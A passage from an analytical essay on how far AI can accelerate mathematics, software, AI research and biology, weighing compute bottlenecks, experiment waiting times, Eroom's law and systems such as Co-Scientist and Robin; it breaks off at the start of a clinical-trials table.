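The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers, shows how far research on computers can go. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with the help of Claude and announced it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading them at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the following day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean could contain a bug, but programmers have written separate versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

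Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement means the same as the original conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake here triggers no error and yields a true theorem about something else. Mathematicians are still arguing about whether the Navier–Stokes proof answers the original prize question, though nobody has found a gap in its logic. Reading the statement takes much less time than reading the proof, so this step slows research only a little.

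Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, reported ten results that cost about $2,000 in tokens to find, and OpenAI's model formalised all of them. Experts who read the nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. AI can probably speed up this check too, because finding related work means searching and reading. One mathematician who looked at some of the October manuscripts thought they already cited other people's work better.

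Expert attention is harder to increase. Buzzard went through thirty October manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven of them were relevant, and only one of them came with a Lean proof. A mathematician at the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing "AI slop". AI could write clearer explanations and answer readers' questions, and OpenAI has promised better exposition. But a person still needs hours or days to understand a difficult new idea.

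Whether this slows mathematics depends on who does the next piece of work. An AI system can use a formalised theorem even if no person understands it, so the number of validated results could keep growing as fast as machines can produce them. But many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and working through a hard proof often gives them new techniques and questions. Measured by what people understand, mathematics will speed up much less, because people read about as fast as before.

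### Code and useful software

Software has much of the same advantage as mathematics, because a computer can run a program and its tests as soon as someone has written them. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and whether a program is useful depends on the people who use it.

The amount of code programmers produce has grown much faster than their own estimates of their productivity, according to evidence collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). One report from Anthropic found that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think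 is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain would be only half the eightfold rise in code.

There are several possible explanations. A model may write ten lines where a person would have written three, and some new code only replaces other new code. People still have to decide what to build and check that it works. Self-reports are weak evidence in either direction, since an influential 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The models' strengths and weaknesses also fit the pattern. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run faster or score higher, which a computer can measure at once, but they still do badly on complex debugging.

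De Moura says that proving a program free of bugs used to cost about ten times as much as writing it, so companies only did it for critical software such as cryptography. If AI lowers that cost, as it has for formalisation in mathematics, ordinary programs could get the same kind of check as a theorem. The check would show that a program meets its specification, but the specification might not match what users want.

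### Why AI research needs experiments

AI research is much more like an experimental science than like other software work. Nobody can prove in advance that a new way of training a model will make it better, so researchers have to train models with and without the change and compare them. An idea that works in a small model may still fail in a large one. These tests use experimental compute, the computing power that runs experiments rather than the AI that plans them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%.

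AI research depends on compute as biology depends on mice and reagents. Compute is easier to buy more of, but companies cannot add chips as fast as they can add automated researchers, and researchers in other sciences want the same chips. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

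This also matters to the other sciences, because it affects how much AI thinking they can use. If AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster on existing hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion, the other sciences would get far more and far better thinking within a year or so. If experiments hold AI research back, these gains would come more gradually, as companies build more data centres.

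### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptics' argument and then tries to answer it. Sceptics argue that, past some point, adding AI researchers to code experiments wouldn't help, because the computers needed to run them would already be fully in use. On this view, progress would then slow down, not just stop accelerating, because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments.

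Epoch AI quantifies this argument by putting compute and thinking into the same kind of formula as Jones's, with a θ of about −0.4 taken from manufacturing. Davidson assumes that the two inputs start with equal weight and calculates that, at this θ, unlimited thinking with today's compute could improve AI software at about six times the present speed.

Davidson's result depends heavily on the equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. The last column of the table shows Davidson's calculation with a weight of one third on thinking instead of one half.

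| θ | Top speed if thinking has a weight of one half | Top speed if thinking has a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

Davidson thinks θ for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0, above nearly all the estimates from the rest of the economy, which he puts at −1.2 to −0.15. This is partly because those estimates come from settings in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold. The estimates also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. A survey of eight AI researchers suggested that this difference matters, with a median guess that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company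 were as good as its best one. Estimates of θ also tend to rise when economists look over longer periods, because firms find new ways of working that suit what they have plenty of, and Davidson expects fast-thinking AI to reorganise its research in days or weeks.

His other reasons are specific to AI research. Researchers need compute only to run experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments therefore grows along with the amount of thinking. This is his best reply, because the whole objection assumes that number is fixed. He adds that there are many routes to better AI, including cleverer use of small experiments, better training data and better tools around an existing model, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

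Davidson also argues that the low limits in the table are implausible. He thinks that with trillions of superintelligent researchers, AI software would surely improve more than ten times as fast as now, because they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and make every part of the system more efficient. This argument is weaker because it rests on intuition and conversations with AI researchers. As Davidson himself points out, a sceptic who believes that experiments limit the speed of progress would accept the low limit.

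A commenter on his post raises a problem for both sides. The formula starts from the present mix of people and compute and assumes that neither is already holding the other back. Suppose that one slow researcher, Bob, had all the computing power of today's AI companies. Starting from Bob, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed up his work only about fourfold, which is absurd because the companies' present staff already work far more than four times as fast as he would. So the top speeds in the table depend on the starting mix, and nobody has shown that today's mix is the right one to use.

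Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back an intelligence explosion in its early stages. He says the choice between θ = −0.2 and θ = 0 makes little difference until thinking has increased about 100,000-fold. But with equal weights in the formula, 100 times as much thinking speeds up progress about 6 times at θ = −0.2 and 10 times at θ = 0, and 1,000 times as much speeds it up about 10 and 32 times. A threefold gap is large when the question is whether progress outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

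### Compute or near-frontier experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking replaces compute in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and used the companies' choices to infer how replaceable each input is. When computing gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company will use more computing per employee, and the percentage increase is the elasticity of substitution, σ. A σ above 1 corresponds to a θ above zero, so there is no ceiling, and a σ below 1 corresponds to a θ below zero. The θ of −0.4 from manufacturing corresponds to a σ of about 0.7.

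They estimated σ in two ways. The first uses researchers and compute as the two inputs and gives a σ of 2.58, which means one can easily replace the other. The second replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are of no use without more experiments.

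Whether companies seem able to replace one research input with another can depend on whether we count units of compute or experiments. Suppose the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth, the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, and companies spend a growing share of their money on computing. They are buying enough extra compute to raise its share of spending even as its price falls, which is how firms behave when one input can replace another. But an experiment at a fixed fraction of the largest run now costs ten times more, so the same spending also fits how firms behave when an input becomes more expensive and they can't do without it.

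The data aren't good enough to show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they admit that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. OpenAI's 90% for experiments in the same year is far from a third, but the exact fraction doesn't affect the result unless it changes over time. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they had to guess many of the wages.

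Davidson argues that progress in algorithms is not limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world can run far fewer experiments near that size than ten years ago, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. On the other side, Cunningham and colleagues cite work that found algorithms improving about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If the best new ideas help mainly at large scale, researchers can't find all of them with small experiments, and they need a lot of computing power to benefit from them. But people may have found ideas that suit large models because they were building large models, and a company short of chips might have looked for different ones.

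### Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between these two readings by asking how strong the feedback is now. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even though the number of people and the amount of compute stay the same. Their model follows one improvement around the loop. A better AI makes research more productive, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next AI better. The acceleration sustains itself if

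(growth in algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth in research effort) × (gain in research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability gained per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The last factor is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the first factor to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

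Cunningham and colleagues measure the actual gain from February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent. The company's best model gained 16 points between then and Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out at about 9% per point. That is below the 15% threshold, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself yet, though the gain per point has been rising. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive over those 16 points.

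The 9% is probably too high. It relies on self-reports and covers only engineers' work, while research effort also includes the experiments their machines run. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, the figure falls to about 3%. But the threshold may be too high as well. Cunningham and colleagues took the growth in efficiency from a 2024 estimate, but they also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when the whole process of building a model is counted. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%. The loop therefore seems likely to be too weak, but this is not certain. The companies already hold most of the data needed to test it.

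Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrower acceleration, which they think is more likely in the near term. AI might keep improving at tasks with clear scores, such as making algorithms run faster or proving theorems, but improve much more slowly at everything else. That would widen the gap that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect between mathematics and the slower sciences.

### What OpenAI's figures count

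OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the most detailed account so far of how a company uses AI in its own research. It reports that in mid-August agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. By August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days.

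The figure of 3.1 measures how long agents run. It comes to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day, including the time of agents that other agents started, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. It doesn't measure the quality of the work, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent finding a better algorithm. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

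OpenAI also reports that, among researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August 2026. This measure is closer to research output, but OpenAI's compute also grew a great deal over the same period, so better agents may explain only part of the rise. OpenAI warns that progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

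There are signs of what those tasks are. In more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. This fits the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which 15 of the 25 researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said that producing ideas is easy and the hard part is telling good ones from bad ones. The people at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part, so these proportions are weak evidence about researchers in general.

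The best evidence in OpenAI's account that compute is scarce is what happened after the company restricted work on its Astra models on 7 August because of early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers almost immediately moved other experiments onto the free machines, which offset about 85% of the drop, as one would expect if worthwhile experiments were already waiting for computing power.

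## Whether better reasoning can replace laboratory experiments

A company can buy more computers, but it can't make cells work faster by spending more money. According to the biologist Blekhman in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, researchers may have to breed mice for many months to get the right genes, and with some diseases they see a first useful result only once the animals have aged.

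Suppose a project needs ten serial rounds of experiments, each with two weeks of thinking and four weeks of waiting. The table shows how long the project takes if AI makes the thinking instant, if better choices cut the number of rounds to four, or both.

| | Ten rounds | Four well-chosen rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of thinking per round | 60 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Instant thinking | 40 weeks | 16 weeks |

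Instant thinking alone makes the project 1.5 times as fast. Cutting the rounds to four helps more, even without faster thinking, and doing both makes the project 3.75 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would mean finishing in six weeks, which leaves time for only one round. AI would then have to get everything right the first time or shorten the wait.

Blekhman applies Amdahl's law to a project in which reading and forming hypotheses take only 5% of the time, so speeding them up barely shortens the project. That holds as long as the project needs the same experiments as before. Optimists, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, argue that better thinking would make many of those experiments unnecessary.

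Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case that better reasoning can replace experiments. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. One objection is that such an AI would still have to wait for experiments. They answer it in an online supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They accept that waiting limits even very fast thinkers, but they say that thinking can take the place of many experiments. Most of their suggestions are to use old data better, run simulations, choose more informative experiments, or build faster tools.

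### Getting more from existing data

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of using old data is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new data in 1919, when they photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse to measure how far the Sun's gravity bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. In their view, scientists insist on new observations mainly to protect themselves from hindsight and wishful thinking, and a better reasoner could do without that protection.

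*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 study in which chemists trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed attempts to make new compounds. Using this information, most of which had previously been discarded, the model picked better conditions for making further compounds than experienced chemists did.

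But in both cases somebody had already made the measurements. Einstein explained a number that astronomers had worked out decades earlier. When nobody has measured something and no theory predicts it, more reasoning doesn't supply the value. Suppose two proteins rise and fall together in every tumour sample collected so far. No analysis of those samples can show which protein drives the growth. To find out, a researcher has to block one and leave the other alone.

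Published biology is a poor record of what biologists have tried. Journals leave out most failures, as well as practical know-how such as which recipes work only with adjustments that nobody wrote down. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) compares training AI on this kind of text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed mainly argues that AI won't quickly master business or warfare, but his point that learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples also applies to biology. Laboratory notebooks do contain records of failed experiments, but AI can't learn from them until laboratories share them.

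### Simulating the experiment

Bisht and colleagues give an example from research on solid electrolytes, the materials that would carry charge inside a new type of battery. A quantum-mechanical calculation of whether a material is stable takes hours, while an attempt to make it can take months. Replacing the attempt with the calculation would make a project hundreds of times faster, but the calculation gives only a rough indication of stability, and it doesn't show whether a company can manufacture the material or whether the battery will last.

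Simulation works best when people know the rules of the system they are simulating. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that AI systems can learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. Engineers know the laws of motion and can check the result on a real robot in minutes, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for a living cell.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, suggests that AI can make predictions without working from the underlying rules. Researchers had spent decades trying to calculate from physics how a protein folds. AlphaFold instead learned the patterns from examples, and did far better. Blekhman quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, describing the result as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year".

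DeepMind trained AlphaFold on laboratory measurements from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists started in 1971 and that held well over 100,000 protein structures by 2020. AlphaFold also relies on huge collections of protein sequences from many species. Its success is therefore good evidence that AI can get much more out of existing measurements than people can, but weak evidence that AI can do without them. Few other questions in biology have a comparable archive, with a clear answer in every entry.

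Researchers who want an AlphaFold for whole cells would first have to run a great many experiments to collect the measurements, even if the model could later save experiments. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, identifies the speed of experiments and the complexity of biology as the two problems to solve before anyone can build broadly useful AI models of cells.

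Chaotic systems are hard to predict even when people know the rules. Amodei's example is three bodies moving under each other's gravity. If errors in the starting measurements double every day, measurements that are a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. It isn't clear how much this matters for medicine. Averages are often predictable even when the details are not, and a doctor needs to know whether a tumour will shrink, not the path of every molecule in it.

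### Choosing experiments that reveal more

An experiment with two possible results can at best halve the number of possibilities. Ten rounds of such experiments can pick out one possibility from 1,024. Doing the same in four rounds requires about six distinguishable results per round, since 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 is 1,296. A better thinker can reduce the number of rounds by ruling out possibilities beforehand or by designing experiments with more distinguishable results.

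Testing mixtures can get more information from each round of an experiment. Suppose one of 15 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A laboratory could test about half of the compounds together, then half of those that remain, and find the right one in four rounds. It could also number the compounds in binary, from 0001 to 1111, and prepare four mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the first, third and fourth mixtures kill the bacterium and the second doesn't, the answer is compound 1011, which is number 11. The laboratory still runs four tests, but it can run them at the same time and wait for results only once.

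Yudkowsky and Soares suggest doing this on a large scale, running many tests at once and using AI to untangle the results. Real mixtures are messier than the example, because several compounds may work or one may cancel out another, and fast, abundant reasoning is useful for that analysis. But a laboratory can only mix compounds it already has, and chemists still have to wait if they need the first results to decide what to make next.

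Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes to show that people manage with fewer tests when they have to. Programmers test constantly because it costs them almost nothing. Engineers who build a probe get one launch, so they spend years on the design, pack in as many experiments as they can and make the equipment flexible enough to run new ones from Earth. This is a good example of thinking replacing tests, but the engineers also rely on their understanding of gravity, vacuum and radiation, and on testing many of the parts on the ground.

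They also suggest skipping the test and building something that works whichever guess is right. They say that the first GPS satellites had one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. A doctor cannot do the same by giving a patient ten untested drugs in case one works, because the harms would add up.

AI may also be worse at choosing experiments than its general ability suggests. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two areas of natural science, and the answers converged on similar ideas. If a million AI researchers favour the same few experiments, they will mostly duplicate each other's work. Bisht and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of simulated research in which models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues blame the way companies train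 models, so they don't expect larger models to fix the problem without changes in training. However, these results come from ageing models and are weak evidence about the powerful AI that Amodei has in mind.

### Inventing faster ways to measure

Amodei's argument relies most on new tools, which he thinks AI could discover ten times as often. He recalls that when he measured proteins in biological samples, even very large datasets were noisy and left out important facts, including which type of cell a protein came from, which part of the cell it was in, and what stage of growth the cell had reached. A better instrument can record those facts, which better analysis can't recover from the data. This is why he is optimistic about Alzheimer's disease, which he thinks scientists have failed to understand largely because they can't isolate one biological effect from all the others.

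Faster tools can also shorten the waits. If a new method cut each wait in the ten-round project from four weeks to one, the project would take ten weeks with instant thinking, less than if the number of rounds were cut to four instead. With both changes, it would take four weeks, one-fifteenth of the original 60.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as their example. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine tools that nobody has built, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to test, or bacteria that respond to radio signals so that an AI can direct an experiment without waiting for people.

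Designing a tool takes rounds of experiments too, so the benefit comes late. In the genome project it came after about eleven years. Money and organisation can also shorten some delays without new science. Blekhman points to Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced in 2026 that it could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It did this by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby.

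### Eroom's law

The history of drug research is the best test of whether faster tools bring faster results, and the evidence is mostly discouraging. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the improvements in tools. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays takes less than a thousandth of the labour it took 50 years earlier, and testing a collection of compounds against a protein costs a tenth of what it did in the mid-1990s.

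Over much of the same period, drugs became far more expensive to develop. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall overall. In 2012 Jack Scannell, a former neuroscientist and investment analyst, named the trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips keep getting exponentially better.

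Scannell and Bosley use a model of how laboratories choose drugs to explain the contrast. Every candidate has a score in a laboratory test and a true performance in people, which nobody knows yet. The correlation between the two, called the test's predictive validity, is 0 if the test is useless and 1 if it ranks candidates perfectly. The laboratory keeps the candidates with the highest scores, so testing more candidates lets it be more selective.

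The table uses their formula to show what share of the candidates kept would work in people, assuming that one in a hundred of all candidates would.

| Candidates the laboratory keeps | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.5 | Validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 12% | 21% | 35% | 52% |
| Best 1 in 100,000 | 15% | 28% | 46% | 67% |
| Best 1 in 1,000,000 | 19% | 35% | 57% | 79% |

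A laboratory whose test has a validity of 0.4 can raise its success rate from 21% to 35% by testing a hundred times as many candidates. It gets the same improvement by raising the validity to 0.5. Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug research would regard a difference of 0.1 as small and a tenfold gain in testing as large, so these researchers are likely to invest in more testing when they should invest in better tests. Extra testing does little with a poor test because the highest scores are mostly the test's errors. It helps more when the test is already good and good candidates are much rarer than one in a hundred.

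Validity also matters when a laboratory runs several tests in a row. Suppose it uses four, and each passes only scores in the top tenth. If every test has a validity of 0.9, and the tests agree with each other equally well, the laboratory has to screen 22 candidates for each good one it finds, and 91% of those that pass all four tests are good. At 0.3, it has to screen about 739, and only 48% of those that pass are good. A single test at 0.9 also needs fewer candidates per success than three tests at 0.6 (14 compared with 70).

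This could explain Eroom's law if tests became less predictive while researchers ran more of them. Scannell and Bosley suggest why tests would become less predictive. A test that predicts well soon yields good treatments, after which nobody needs it. Researchers then move on to diseases that have no good test and use bad ones instead.

*A Conversation with Jack Scannell* gives an example of a good test. In the early 1970s, chemists working on drugs to reduce stomach acid gave the compounds to animals and measured acid, drug levels and side effects together. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but it told them most of what they needed to know. By contrast, Scannell says the animal tests for diseases in which brain cells die are typically wrong.

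The explanation remains a hypothesis, because nobody recorded the validity of laboratory tests over those 60 years. Scannell named other causes in 2012 and still thinks they are broadly right. New drugs have to compete with good, cheap old ones, regulators have become more cautious, and companies got into the habit of solving problems by spending more. In *The predictive validity crisis* (2025), Scannell and Singh treat the loss of validity as central to the problem. The recent record fits this view reasonably well. The fall stopped around 2010, and the trend has been flat since. Scannell and Bosley think approvals picked up from about 2012 because researchers had found better tests for certain cancers and for rare diseases with a strong, simple genetic cause.

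### AI for better tests

In the table, AI that designs more molecules, or screens more of them on a computer, moves a laboratory down a column, while AI that makes the test more like a patient moves it to the right. Scannell told Lubroth that the first AI drug companies often chose tests that were easy to automate. He said that feeding AI data from poor biological models just increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He isn't against screening more candidates, though, because it helps when the test is good. With a validity of 0.3, a hundred times as many candidates adds 7 percentage points to the success rate; with 0.6, it adds 27.

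Reasoning can sometimes improve a test without new technology, by combining several poor tests that are wrong for different reasons. If four tests each have a validity of 0.4 and their errors are unrelated, their average has a validity of about 0.66. If they all make the same errors, the average stays at 0.4. This limits Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion to replace a slow, reliable experiment with many quick, unreliable ones in parallel. A hundred runs of the same mouse experiment show precisely what a drug does in mice, but the drug may still fail in people.

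Scannell has acted on this idea himself. He co-founded Etheros, which is developing a drug for diseases of the ageing brain, after seeing positive results from 12 studies in macaques, rats, mice and pigs with very different kinds of brain or nerve damage. He jokingly calls this approach "uncorrelated wrongness". The argument is appealing, but he has a stake in it, and it still needs results in people.

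It is hard to tell whether a new test is better than the old one. To be reasonably confident that its validity is 0.5 and not 0.4, researchers would need about 250 drugs with results both in the test and in people. For most diseases, far fewer exist. AI cannot make up for this shortage by reasoning, because the missing data must come from patients. It could at least do the long, dull work of gathering the human results that already exist and comparing them with each animal or cell test.

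People have little reason to do that work now. Academics build careers on exciting findings, and Scannell says that researchers rarely admit their tests are poor, for fear that managers will cancel their projects. A company that pays for a better test may lose the benefit, because competitors can copy the drug target as soon as the company publishes early results in people. Cheap AI labour would lower the cost of the work, but it wouldn't remove these disincentives.

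### Co-Scientist and Robin

In May 2026 the journal *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that do much of the thinking in a research project. Google DeepMind developed Co-Scientist, and the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse developed Robin. Nature Asia's press release about both, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), stresses that the developers want the systems to assist scientists, not replace them.

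Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents built on the Gemini model. One agent proposes hypotheses from the published literature and another criticises them. A third runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and rates them the way chess players are rated. Other agents then combine and refine the winners. Most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases, so the system mainly gets more out of existing data.

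In one test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist a question about why some superbugs are immune to antibiotics. His team had spent a decade on the answer and had not yet published it. Co-Scientist reached it in two days, according to the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*. But the decade also included proving the answer, which Co-Scientist did not do. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) note that a hypothesis from AI can take decades to validate. According to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, the hypotheses pointed to the same experiments that had taken the team years. So Co-Scientist might have spared the team some unsuccessful lines of research, though nobody knows how much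 of the decade those took up.

The liver study is more informative because it compared the system's choices with a scientist's. Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue, and drugs that looked promising in the laboratory have often failed in patients. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how chemical changes that switch genes on and off might contribute to the disease. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein. Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who led the work, picked two other targets from the literature.

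The team tested the drugs on tiny liver-like clusters grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring, but neither of Peltz's choices did. The best-known of the successful drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer medicine. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring.

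Five targets are too few to prove much. If two of the five had succeeded at random, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The researchers added the drugs on day 13 of growing the clusters and measured scarring between days 17 and 31, and a better hypothesis would not have made the cells grow faster. For patients, it matters more whether these clusters predict the human disease better than earlier tests did, and only results in patients can show that.

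Co-Scientist also proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the system picked one of them, KIRA6, without further human input. The drugs showed promise in cell lines, which are cancer cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes. Under Scannell and Bosley's model, the value of these findings depends on how well cell lines predict results in patients.

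*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes using the AI system Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin went through the whole research loop twice, with people carrying out the experiments.

1. Robin searched the literature and suggested helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste.
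2. It ranked possible drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them on cells.
3. It analysed the results and found that a compound called Y-27632 increased the clearing.
4. It proposed measuring which genes the compound affected. The researchers did so, and Robin's analysis pointed to a gene that helps cells get rid of fats.
5. It used the first results to choose a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors already use for another eye disease, glaucoma.

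The project took 2.5 months, from the idea of building Robin to submitting the paper. Rodriques and colleagues give only this total, so we can't tell how much of it was thinking and how much was waiting. Two rounds in a few months is fast, but these were quick tests of existing drugs on cells. The *Nature* paper appeared a year after the first announcement and adds tests on cells closer to those in the human eye, as well as a second possible drug. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, members of the team accept that ripasudil needs more validation and is not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by DeepMind's Go-playing program.

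According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's article, Robin proposed that the first experiment use cells taken directly from human eyes and the natural waste those cells clear away. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line and plastic beads, which were easier to get and quicker to work with. This was a sensible way to save time, but it may have lowered the test's predictive validity. The reader also suggests testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones. If the low-ranked drugs worked just as often, Robin's ranking would not be saving any experiments.

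## Clinical trials: what AI can shorten and what it cannot

Ripasudil and vorinostat, the drugs that Robin and Co-Scientist suggested, have a head start because doctors already prescribe both for other diseases and know their main side effects. A new molecule has no such record, and a company usually has to run three phases of trials in people before a regulator will approve it for sale.

### From a target to an approved drug

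A candidate drug is a molecule that acts on a target, usually a protein that helps cause the disease. If it does well in cells and animals, the company asks for permission to give it to people. Phase I tests safety and dose in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase II tests the drug in perhaps a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or the standard treatment in a larger group, and the company sends the results to the regulator.

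The success rates in the table come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which covers 2014 to 2023. The lengths are rough averages from the 2010s.

| Stage | Typical length | Share of drugs that succeed | Drugs left, out of 100 that started |
|---|---|---|---|
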